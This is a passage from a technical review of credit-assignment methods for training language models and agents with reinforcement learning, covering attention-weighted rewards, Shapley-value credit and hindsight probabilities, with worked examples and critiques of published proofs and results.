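Only the film reviews give strong evidence that the attention weights matter. There, ABC reached the same score as training with the final reward in fewer than half as many steps, and equal shares did worse than both. A variant that used attention from the model writing the reviews, instead of from the reward model, did no better than the final reward alone. In dialogue, equal shares achieved about 86% of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out. For summaries, the intervals for ABC and equal shares overlap.

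In AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated evaluation, ABC's dialogue answers beat those from ordinary training 69% of the time. This comparison did not include equal shares. When the researchers required longer film reviews, training with only a final reward became unstable, while every method with token rewards, including equal shares, stayed stable.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every token's share has the same sign, so the good and bad parts of a response are rewarded or penalized together. The sign is also partly arbitrary, because a reward model learns from comparisons between responses, and adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change its predictions about people's preferences. Subtracting 3 from every score would turn r = 2 into −1 and make every token's credit negative. PPO's value network can offset much of this during training, but the shares still don't show which tokens helped.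 In RED, the constant cancels because each credit is the difference between two scores.

### ARES

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, go back to simulated robots and simple games. Their method, ARES, trains a small Transformer to predict the return from a complete episode. To compute a step's reward, it sets all the final attention weights to zero except the one on that step, runs the rest of the network, and uses the output as the reward.

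The remaining weight keeps its original size and multiplies the step's contents, so the reward depends on both. Unlike the weight alone, the reward can be negative. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the rewards need not add up to the return. Holmes and Chi impose no constraint on the total and justify the method only by its practical results.

ARES stores the reward of each state-action pair in the data. During training, the agent receives the reward of the stored pair closest to its current one. An agent can exploit mistakes in these rewards if their total is not constrained. In a grid where the agent has to avoid a cliff, a positive reward on the wrong square would make it step onto that square repeatedly. Holmes and Chi describe this problem as difficult to overcome.

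The tests of ARES covered 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with 10 runs each. With episodes recorded while another agent learned the task, ARES came fairly close to the results of training on the true step rewards in ten combinations and did poorly in three. With small sets of random episodes, it beat training on the delayed reward in seven combinations, matched it in four and did worse in two. ARES worked well for a walking robot and badly for HalfCheetah, although the two tasks have states and actions of the same size.

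These experiments don't show whether attention assigns credit better than other forms of return decomposition. Holmes and Chi compared ARES with an imitation method and a method designed for less delayed rewards, but not with RUDDER, IRCR or randomised return decomposition. They list IRCR as untested on fully delayed rewards, although Gangwani and colleagues tested it by giving agents the whole return at the end of each episode.

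### Attention over an agent's turns

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) argues that redistribution methods, including ARES and ABC, typically assume simple states and actions that recur often, while language agents rarely write the same message twice. The objection applies more to ARES, which has to find a similar stored step, than to ABC, which already works on text.

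*Hybrid Advantage Shaping with Goal-Aware Attention for Per-Turn Credit Assignment*, a Stanford student project by Li, Rodriguez and Leventis, applies attention to whole turns. A small network called TurnRD reads the finished episode and gives each turn a weight wₜ and a score vₜ. Training makes Σ wₜvₜ match the outcome, but the agent's rewards are the scores alone, each shifted by the same amount so that they add up to the outcome. For example, scores of 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, so if the outcome is 1, each score is reduced by 0.25. The second turn then gets a reward of −0.75, whereas an attention weight can't be negative.

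The students acknowledge that the outcome alone does not determine the weights and scores. TurnRD has access to later turns when it scores earlier ones, so it could give every turn a score equal to the outcome. The sum would then match the outcome for any weights, and the shift would produce an equal split.

The trainer also normalises the credits at each turn number across several attempts at the same task, then averages the result with GRPO's advantage. The normalised credits no longer add up to the outcome, and the third turns of two attempts may occur in quite different states.

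With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 80.5% to 91.3% on WebShop and from about 70% to 80% on ALFWorld. The agent never received the attention weights as rewards, so the improvement doesn't show that they assign credit well.

*Self-Credit* (2026) selects turns using the agent's own summary of its episode instead of attention weights. The trainer credits the turns that the summary cites. On a search benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped to 32.5% when the trainer credited random turns instead, and to 27.7% when it credited every turn. Replacing the chosen turns with random ones would also be a useful test for attention methods.

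### Is attention an explanation?

All these methods assume that a large weight on a step means the prediction depends on that step. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on networks that classify text or answer questions. Most of these networks used a bidirectional LSTM followed by an attention layer.

The first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the attention weights' rank correlations with these measures were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On one set of newsgroup posts, the correlations were close to zero. The two other measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

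Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but the researchers found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. They argue that a network learns its attention and its other parts together, so weights inserted from outside don't describe anything the network would do. Attention can also provide one explanation without being the only possible one. They add that some of the tasks barely needed attention. With equal weights, the score on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect.

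To test whether learned weights contain useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. Alternative weights from a network trained to attend differently gave only 0.700. On one medical task, though, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

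For credit assignment, Jain and Wallace's correlations are the more serious warning. Attention weights often disagree with how much the predicted return changes when a step is removed, and that change is closer to faithful credit. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights also show that an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a unique division of credit. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggest that the weights can still help training, as they did in ABC's film reviews. Their tests also suggest comparing the weights with equal shares, as Chan and colleagues did, and training the predictor several times to see whether the credit changes.

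The warning probably applies more to ABC than to SECRET or ARES. An LSTM's internal state at each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on those words too. With a network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.65. SECRET and ARES have only one attention layer, while ABC uses the last layer of a deep model, where earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. Large language models also often put heavy weight on the first token or on punctuation. ABC's rescaling discards the weight on the prompt, but not the weight on punctuation in the response.

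Even a perfect explanation of a prediction would not faithfully assign credit, because the best predictor of success, such as a passing test report, may not have caused it. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the attention weights of a network that predicts future states to guide how a learned reward is spread over an episode. It does not use the weights directly as rewards, because a step can similarly matter for predicting what happens next without being worth a correspondingly large reward.

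## Shapley values: averaging a step's contribution over combinations of steps

Removing one step at a time and checking whether the outcome changes can miss steps that matter. Suppose a coding agent repairs the code (step A), installs a missing package (step B), and then installs the same package again with another tool (step C). The tests pass if the agent repaired the code and installed the package at least once. Removing A makes the tests fail, so A gets a credit of 1. Removing only B or only C leaves the tests passing, so B and C each get 0, even though removing both would make the tests fail.

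Several credit methods for language models compare outcomes in this way. Zhang lists SPRO, which removes one reasoning step and measures how far the probability of a correct answer falls, and C3 and CCPO, which remove one agent turn at a time.

The Shapley value instead averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let v(S) be what the players in a set S achieve without the others. With n players, player i's Shapley value is

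φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The formula is easier to picture as a queue. The players join one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average amount by which v rises when player i joins.

The three steps of the coding agent can join in six orders. Step B completes the requirements in the order A, B, C, and step C does so in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, step A completes them. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the repair (A) and 1/6 for each installation (B and C).

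Shapley showed that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v of all the players minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.

The axioms settle how to divide v. Whether v describes the task correctly is a separate matter.

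The positive credit for the second installation can also teach an agent to install packages twice. If the agent does something irrelevant in its third turn instead, the repair and the first installation get 1/2 each and the third turn gets 0. The tests pass either way, so training should not favor either version of the third turn. But a trainer that uses the reward-to-go would favor the second installation, because it would give that turn 1/6 and the irrelevant turn 0. The credit for the first installation also depends on whether a second one follows, so Shapley credit is not causal in RUDDER's sense.

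### What it means for a step to be absent

A company can often carry on with one employee missing, but later turns in an episode depend on earlier ones and may stop making sense without them.

Suppose a trainer deletes turns from the original coding episode and reruns the rest exactly as recorded. The repair changes lines that the bad edit wrote, so without the bad edit it has nothing to change, and the tests fail. The tests also fail if the trainer keeps the bad edit but deletes the repair. If these two turns are the players, each gets a credit of 1/2, so the agent gets as much credit for breaking the code as for repairing it.

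A trainer can replace the missing step with neutral filler, such as blank text or an action that does nothing. This keeps the other steps in position, but a reward model that learned from complete responses may score text with gaps unpredictably. The trainer can instead draw a replacement from a reference policy and let the agent continue from there. This makes the new episode coherent, but the trainer has to run it. Yang and colleagues, who propose Shapley credit for teams of language-model agents, replay the record up to the missing agent's first turn. The other agents then write new messages with the same random seeds.

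The choice of reference policy can change the credits greatly. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* calculates credits for a 13-step route through a small grid, in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly all the steps get similar credit when the reference policy moves at random. If the reference policy instead takes the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls, the credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and some of the moves in the first room. The steps after the door get almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

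Zhang suggests that Shapley credits could serve as a gold standard for checking cheaper methods. That would require agreement on the reference policy first.

### The number of combinations

An episode with T steps has 2ᵀ combinations of steps. The four-turn coding episode has 16, but an episode of 64 turns, the average length in one SWE-bench set-up, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

The usual remedy is to sample random orders of the steps, add the steps one at a time in each order, and average the changes each step makes. The credits from each order add up to the correct total, so the averages do too, but the individual credits can be noisy. Suppose that adding a turn never hurts and that one of the 64 turns has a true credit of 0.016, the average share. After 100 random orders, which take about 6,500 evaluations, the typical error in its estimated credit is still 0.012.

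The Owen value requires less computation because it sorts the steps into groups and counts only the orders in which each group's members join consecutively. But the credits depend on the grouping. If the two installations form one group and the repair is on its own, the repair gets 1/2 and each installation gets 1/4. If the repair and the first installation form one group, the repair gets 3/4, the first installation 1/4 and the second 0.

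### SCAR: phrases as players

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train language models on human preferences. The players are segments of a response. These are single tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases in longer ones, and sentences in the longest. To find v(S), the method keeps the segments in S, replaces the others with blank space, and scores the result with the reward model. Cao and colleagues write that v(S) would ideally be the average score after the policy filled the gaps, and they use blanks as a practical substitute.

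The method approximates the Shapley values with Owen values, grouping neighbouring segments in a hierarchy, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of segments instead of exponentially. Each segment's credit becomes a reward at the segment's last token, and the trainer can keep part of the original reward at the end of the response.

In one example, GPT-2 continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were" by calling the scenes disturbing to sit through and then praising the story. SCAR gives "moving" a credit of 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while ABC, the attention method, puts much of the reward on the final full stop. SCAR also gives "disturbing" −0.5 and "sit" −1.8, although "sit" seems more harmless. This may be because blanking out single words changes how the reward model processes the rest of the phrase.

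Cao and colleagues set the value of an empty response to zero, so the credits add up to the response's score. Theorem 1 therefore applies. They attribute the guarantee to potential-based shaping, but as with ABC, the running total of the credits is not a potential.

The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts over five runs.

| Task | Final reward only | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
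| Positive film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR clearly beats equal shares in all three tasks, so its gains come from more than spreading out the reward. In dialogue, equal shares did worse than the final reward alone, whereas Chan and colleagues found them nearly as good as attention weights.

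The scores probably overstate the improvement in quality. Reward models are usually built on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in scores. On that basis, the gain of 2.75 points for summaries would mean that people preferred SCAR's summary about 94% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, SCAR's summary was preferred to the one from final-reward training only 61% of the time, and to ABC's 60% of the time. The corresponding figures for dialogue, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, were 56% and 55%.

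The extra evaluations take a lot of computation. In one run of each method on the summary task, SCAR with single tokens earned less reward per hour of computation than ABC, while SCAR with phrases earned more than any other method. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model must give meaningful scores to partial responses. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot do this, which limits SCAR's use for reasoning.

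### Suggestions and agents as players

Missing players are less of a problem when the players are suggestions in a list, since each suggestion still makes sense without the others. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains models that offer a user several suggestions. The list earns the rating of its best suggestion, and GRPO would give that reward to every suggestion, including the poor ones.

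Suppose the user rates three options 5, 4 and 3. The list earns 5, and the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. All three options share the first 3 points, the top two share the fourth point, and the best option keeps the fifth. Ai and colleagues multiply these values by the number of options, which gives rewards of 7.5, 4.5 and 3 and keeps the average at 5. Calculating the exact values only requires ranking the options, not going through every combination. When options are simply right or wrong, the right ones share the credit equally, as the two installations did, and the wrong ones get nothing. Ai and colleagues report better results than GRPO in summarisation, code suggestion and film recommendation.

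A team of agents also has few players. Three agents form only eight combinations, although a trainer may have to rerun the task for most of them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that divides up a task and workers that carry out the parts. Its reward combines the accuracy of the final result, each agent's Shapley-based credit, and a score for whether tool calls worked. Causal Agent Replay, which reruns agent episodes with changed steps, also includes a Shapley estimator.

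In Yang and colleagues' proposal, an absent agent either does nothing or is replaced by a frozen reference model. They state that the agents' credits add up to the team's score. By the efficiency axiom, this is true only if the score is zero when every agent is absent. If the frozen models solve the task by themselves, the credits of a successful team add up to zero. Yang and colleagues then divide each agent's credit among its messages according to a judge's labels, which mark each message as helping, hindering or not affecting the agent's contribution. They have not tested the proposal in experiments.

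### Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by researchers at Columbia University, treats an agent's actions as the players and tests combinations of them in a simulator. A coalition mask marks each step of a recorded episode with a 1 or a 0. At a step marked 1, the agent takes a new action from a baseline policy, which during training is its own current policy. At a step marked 0, it repeats the recorded action if the state still matches the record, and otherwise draws a new action from its policy. If Y is the recorded return and Yᶻ the return under mask z, the mask's effect is

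f(z) = Y − Yᶻ.

The credits are the Shapley values of f, so they add up to the recorded return minus the return of an episode in which the baseline policy chose every action.

Wherever the state and action both match the record, the simulator also reuses the recorded reward and next state. Luck that affects both episodes then cancels in the difference. Suppose a coin flip adds either 100 or 0 to the return, and the agent's action adds either 1 or 0. Across episodes, the variation from the coin nearly hides the action's effect. If the coin is flipped before the agent acts and the result is part of the starting state, both episodes share that result, and the difference in return is exactly the action's effect. If the coin is flipped afterwards, changing the action makes the simulator flip it again, and the difference can be as large as 101.

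SkillLuck, the 100-step task described earlier, shows how the masks work. The first choice selects the skill branch, where the last choice decides the reward, or the luck branch, where a coin flip does. In a successful episode on the skill branch by an agent that chooses at random, without discounting, replacing the last choice lowers the average return from 1 to 0.5. Replacing the first lowers it only to 0.75, because half the time the agent picks the skill branch again and its recorded last choice still succeeds. Replacing both lowers it to 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.125 for the first choice and 0.375 for the last. In a successful episode on the luck branch, they are 0.25 and 0, provided the coin's result stays the same.

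The last choice therefore correctly gets no credit on the luck branch. The researchers also report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gives the first choice more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. By this calculation, the first choice does get more credit on the skill branch than in the average episode on the luck branch, where it gets 0, but not more than in a lucky success.

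### Four criteria for causal credit

The researchers require causal credit to meet four criteria:

- Causal admissibility: an action that doesn't affect the outcome gets zero credit.
- Causal power: an action that affects the outcome gets nonzero credit.
- Causal normality: an action gets more credit when the baseline policy is more likely to do something else that would have led to a worse outcome.
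- Causal effect scaling: against the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They offer a proof that Shapley values meet all four, but the argument for causal power has a gap. They show that at least one term in the Shapley sum is nonzero and conclude that the whole sum must be nonzero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose a program fails because of a wrong sign, and the agent makes two edits that each reverse it. Either edit alone would fix the program, but together they restore the bug. Each edit adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both get a credit of zero. Removing one edit at a time would reveal the problem, because the program works when only one edit remains.

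### The estimator and the experiments

The Columbia researchers use each simulated episode to estimate all the steps' credits at once, which avoids running a new set of simulations for every step. The weights are positive for the steps that the mask replaces and negative for the rest. Masks that replace very few or nearly all of the steps have the largest weights, so the method samples them more often. A value network can also stand in for the end of a simulation, which reduces noise but adds bias if the network is wrong.

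Using few masks reduces computation but makes the estimates noisy. In training, the researchers used one mask per episode for SkillLuck and 16 for a second task, Combinatorial Lock. For the credits in the 13-step key-and-door grid, they drew 4,096 masks, half the number of possible combinations.

They trained agents with PPO on these credits and compared them with ordinary PPO, RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and several other methods. On SkillLuck without added noise, some of these methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. When every reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method succeeded more often than any of them. In a similar 100-step task, where only the first action mattered and the noise was ten times as large as that action's effect, the Shapley method succeeded in every run. Ordinary PPO succeeded in about 5% of runs, and REINFORCE, which weights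 actions by complete returns, succeeded in about 58%.

In Combinatorial Lock, the agent must choose correctly at every one of up to 25 positions to earn a reward of 1. At each position, it can instead take a shortcut that ends the episode with slightly less than half that reward. Every method started with one successful episode in memory. The Shapley method was the only one that worked beyond 10 positions, and all the others, including RUDDER, had failed by 15. It also needed a replay buffer that favoured steps with large credits, and PPO with the same buffer failed. The method became less reliable in longer locks, since a random mask rarely leaves a long chain of correct choices intact. With 16 simulated episodes for each recorded one, it used fewer recorded episodes than the other methods but did not save simulation steps overall.

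The researchers also conclude that RUDDER's credit fails three of their criteria and only partly meets another, causal power, largely because it mixes skill with luck. That judgement concerns single episodes. On average, luck does not affect how the actions in a state compare if the redistribution is optimal.

All of these are small tabular environments, in which a program can list every state. Even the key-and-door grid has only 400 states. The method requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. The researchers leave tests on Atari and MuJoCo to future work.

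### What would change with language agents

In SkillLuck, most actions don't affect the next state, so the agent can replace one and still follow the rest of the recorded trajectory. A language agent's state includes its transcript, so rewording a turn changes the state, and the agent has to sample every later turn again.

In the coding episode, replacing any of the first three turns would have kept the agent from reaching that particular repair, so those three turns share the repair's effect equally. In general, Shapley values split the change in value at turn t equally among turns 1 to t. The last column of the table averages the credit over all episodes in which the agent takes the same action in the same state.

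| Turn | Change in value | Shapley credit in this episode | Average Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | +0.2 | +0.275 | +0.2 |
| Makes a bad edit | −0.3 | +0.075 | −0.15 |
| Repairs the edit | +0.6 | +0.225 | +0.2 |
| Submits | +0.1 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

In this successful episode, the bad edit gets positive credit because its share of the later repair outweighs its share of the damage. Over many episodes, the effects of later turns average out to zero and the bad edit's credit averages −0.15, which has the right sign but is only half the edit's advantage. The average credit at turn t is the advantage divided by t, so the hundredth turn gets a hundredth of its advantage.

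This contradicts the paper's claim that weighting each action by its own credit gives the correct policy gradient. The proof multiplies the sum of all the credits by the sum of all the actions' update directions, which amounts to weighting every action by the episode's total credit.

The claim that the credits preserve the best policy similarly holds only when the baseline policy is fixed. Subtracting the baseline's return then lowers every policy's average total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In training, the baseline is the current policy, so every policy's average total is zero and the totals no longer rank the policies. Each turn's average credit still has the right sign, so a language agent could improve with this method, but it would learn most slowly from its final turns.

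## Hindsight probabilities: was the action more likely given the outcome?

Hindsight credit assignment uses finished episodes and needs no simulator. It compares how often an agent takes an action in a given state with how often it took that action in that state in episodes that went on to succeed. An action that is more common in the successful episodes gets positive credit. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019).

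Suppose a coding agent reaches the same state 100 times. It tries a certain fix 20 times, so the policy probability of the fix is 0.2. Thirty of the 100 episodes succeed, so the state's value is 0.3. The agent used the fix in 15 of those 30 successes, so the hindsight probability of the fix is 0.5. The fix is 2.5 times as common among the successes as overall.

### From Bayes' rule to the advantage

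Let h(a | s) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the episode succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

With a reward of 1 or 0, the two chances of success are Q(s, a) and V(s), so

Q(s, a) = V(s) · h(a | s) / π(a | s).

For the fix, this gives 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75, which matches the 15 successes in 20 attempts. The advantage is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) proves this form of the identity for agents that work in turns.

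The advantage can also be written as a weighted return. Since V = Q · π/h,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) · (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s)).

The weight for the fix is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Each successful episode with the fix gives it a credit of 0.6 and each failed one gives it nothing, for an average of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If the return G can take more than two values, the hindsight probability is conditional on G:

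The advantage of action a in state s can be written as A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) · G ], averaged over episodes that take a in s. Here G is the return that followed, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and h(a | s, G) is the hindsight probability that a was chosen, given that return. The factor multiplying G is positive when the action was more likely given the outcome, zero when the outcome makes no difference to its probability, and negative when it was less likely.

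By Bayes' rule, π/h is the probability of that return from s divided by its probability after taking a in s. The subtracted term therefore averages to V(s), provided every nonzero return the policy can get from s is also possible after a.

These weights can give a bad action negative credit in a successful episode. In the earlier example, the agent made the bad edit half the time, and the edit cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. Its hindsight probability is therefore 0.25, and its weight is 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1. GRPO gave the edit +0.6. An action with no effect on the outcome has equal policy and hindsight probabilities, so it gets zero credit in every episode, while under GRPO its credit is zero only on average.

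All this requires the true hindsight probability, which the original method estimates by training a second model to predict the action from the state and what happened later.

### When the outcome gives the action away

The hindsight probability depends on how much detail the outcome includes. Suppose the outcome is the complete set of final files instead of a pass or fail, and the files show which edit the agent made. That edit's hindsight probability is then 1, whether or not it helped. In a successful episode, the bad edit's weight becomes 1 − 0.5/1 = +0.5, and its average credit is +0.15 instead of −0.3. The weighted formula fails because the bad edit can never produce the good edit's final files. The formula for Q remains correct, but each success now counts only towards the edit it contains, so the estimate is at least as noisy as averaging the returns of the episodes with each edit.

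Meulemans, Schug and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis). According to *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026), COCOA estimates how actions contribute to rewards, or to reward-relevant features of the outcome, instead of conditioning on detailed future states. For the coding agent, the outcome would be the test result, which contains no information about the edit except its effect.

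### HCAPO: the agent rescores its own actions

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, dispense with the second model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and has the agent's own language model compute the probability of each action it took. The model writes nothing new, so the computation is fast. An action of L tokens y₁, …, y_L gets the score

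p(a) = exp[ (1 / 5L) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | state, final state, earlier tokens) ].

Dividing by L stops long actions from scoring low merely because they are long, and the 5 is a temperature that brings the scores closer together. HCAPO then computes

ρₜ = p(aₜ) / (mean of p over the episode), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2,

Qₜ = ρₜ · 0.95^(T−t) · R,

where T is the number of steps. It normalises these values across the group of attempts and adds them to GRPO's advantage. In successful episodes it sets negative corrections to zero, so no step gets less than GRPO would give it.

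HCAPO's formula for Q multiplies the hindsight ratio by the return of an episode that already took the action, whereas the identity it comes from uses V, the average return over all episodes from the state. Even with exact ratios, the Q estimate for the fix in the first example would average 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875, although no episode can earn more than 1. The formula preserves the ranking of actions in the same state but exaggerates the differences between them.

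The denominator is a bigger problem. It should be the action's probability without the outcome, but HCAPO never computes that, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out. Tan and colleagues argue that the policy probability is an average of hindsight probabilities over possible outcomes, and substitute the average over the episode's steps. But the steps involve different actions in different states. Suppose an episode has two one-token actions, a routine submission with a probability of 0.9 with or without the outcome, and a repair whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 given the outcome. The true ratios are 1 and 2.5. HCAPO's scores are 0.98 and 0.87, which give ratios of 1.06 and 0.94, so the submission gets more credit than the repair.

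Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the household and shopping tasks, with three runs each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |

HCAPO clearly beats GRPO here, but its lead over GiGPO is mostly within the variation between runs. The baselines come from earlier papers, and the comparison depends on which paper is used. Chakrabarti and Indurthi list GRPO results of 71.4% and 75.0% on WebShop, both higher than HCAPO's. On seven question-answering benchmarks, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for the 7B model, against 47.2% for GiGPO, but the seven scores in their table average 47.3%.

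The hindsight scores take up 8.3% of training time, and it is unclear how much they contribute. The discount factor 0.95^(T−t) also rewards finishing early, and being eight turns closer to the end raises a step's value as much as moving from the lowest permitted hindsight ratio to the highest. HCAPO's shopping episodes did become shorter, at about 5.8 steps compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which Tan and colleagues attribute to hindsight credit suppressing redundant actions. However, their ablation varies the weight of the whole step term, which changes the discount and the hindsight ratio together. A run with every ratio fixed at 1 would separate their effects.

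Optional smoothing averages each step's value with the next step's. The researchers added it because the model sometimes gave low scores to preparatory actions, such as walking to a place or opening an object, even though success depended on them. Smoothing raised the 7B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%.

### Other ways to get the ratio

Three later methods replace HCAPO's estimate.

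| Method | Estimate of the hindsight ratio | Requirement | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Action's score with the outcome, relative to other steps | Final state | 8.3% of training time |
| RELACE | Action's score with the outcome, divided by its score without | Final state, similar states | 8.0% of training time |
| TreeHCA | Change in the likelihood of the correct answer | Reference answer | 9–11% more time than a similar tree method |
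| GraphHCA | Chance of success after the action, divided by the chance before | Identical states across attempts | 0.06% of training time |

RELACE adds the missing denominator by scoring each action with both the original prompt and a prompt containing the final observation, then dividing the second score by the first. It still divides this ratio by the episode's average and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then compares the weighted returns of actions taken in similar states, as GiGPO does with unweighted returns. With the 1.5B model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop.

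In an ablation on WebShop, weighting returns by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, compared with GiGPO's published 73.8%. This suggests that the denominator helps, although the full method's results varied by 2.7 points between runs. The comparison with GiGPO is harder to interpret because RELACE used a discount factor of 0.6 and GiGPO used 0.95. At 0.6, finishing one turn sooner multiplies a step's value by 1.67, while the hindsight weight changes it by a factor of at most 1.5.

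TreeHCA uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the hindsight ratio h/π as Q/V, the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For search agents that answer factual questions, Mukherjee and colleagues approximate this ratio by how much a turn changes the model's average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. If a turn lowers that average by more than 0.14, the method returns to the state before the turn, tries two alternatives, and favours the one with the higher score, while keeping the original path for comparison.

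Favoring promising branches makes success look more common than it is under the policy. When passing results back up the tree, TreeHCA compensates by weighting each branch in inverse proportion to its score. Suppose two branches are equally likely under the policy and have scores of 1 and 3. Sampling in proportion to the scores selects them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Weights of 2 and 2/3 bring each branch's share back to one half.

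The correction is exact for that sampling scheme, but the actual tree also contains the original turns, which the policy produced without favoring high scores. If an original turn scores 0.5 and its alternative 1.5, the original gets three quarters of the weight. The tree therefore overweights turns that TreeHCA singled out because they looked bad. Mukherjee and colleagues judge the practical version by experiment. On multi-step questions, it reached 48.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 50.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 47.6% and 48.6% for the best alternatives. In a test with a single run of each version, branching where the hindsight score fell gave 51.8%, compared with 51.2% for branching where the model was uncertain and 49.0% for branching at random.

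*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the language-model scores. If the environment is deterministic and the chance of success depends only on its current state, the hindsight ratio is V after the action divided by V before it. For the four turns of the coding episode, the ratios are 1.5, 0.5, 3 and 1.1. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying by V before the turn gives +0.2, −0.3, +0.6 and +0.1, the changes in value from the first table. Under these conditions, an exact hindsight ratio adds no information about a turn to what an exact value function already provides.

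GraphHCA merges identical states from eight attempts at a task into one graph. It gives successful endings a value of 1 and failed endings a value of 0. It then works backwards, averaging over the actions the agent took and multiplying by 0.95 at each step. If half the visits to a state lead straight to success and half straight to failure, the state's value is 0.475. A step's raw credit is the change in the logarithm of this value. GraphHCA normalises the credits among actions from the same state and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

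With the 1.5B model, GraphHCA succeeded on 95.7% of ALFWorld tasks. When the researchers replaced the average over actions with the best recorded continuation, success dropped to 90.1%. The average reflects how often the agent fails after reaching a state, while the best continuation may be a lucky one. But the graph helps only when states recur. If the agent visits a state only once, the step credit there is zero and only GRPO's equal credit remains. Two attempts to fix a software bug may share few states after the first edits. Merging states also ignores how many turns remain and what the agent remembers, both of which can affect its chance of success.

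### Does a prompted probability match the conditional probability?

Bayes' rule requires the frequency of an action among the agent's own successful episodes. A prompted model instead estimates what it would do if someone told it the outcome. The two quantities can differ even for a very capable model.

One TreeHCA example asks which team Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. One attempt answers "San Antonio Spurs" without further research and fails. Another searches again, finds the Oklahoma City Thunder and succeeds. If this pattern is typical, the extra search is more likely in successful attempts than in attempts overall. But when the prompt already contains the correct answer, there is little reason to search, so the model may assign the search a lower probability.

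RELACE's training logs provide stronger evidence of a mismatch. With true conditional probabilities, knowing the outcome cannot make the recorded actions harder to predict on average, because one could ignore it. Yet on WebShop, the average score over the first 50 training steps was 0.92 with the original prompt and 0.28 with the outcome, and over the last 50 steps it was 0.92 and 0.69. The scores are averages per token, so the rule need not hold exactly, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

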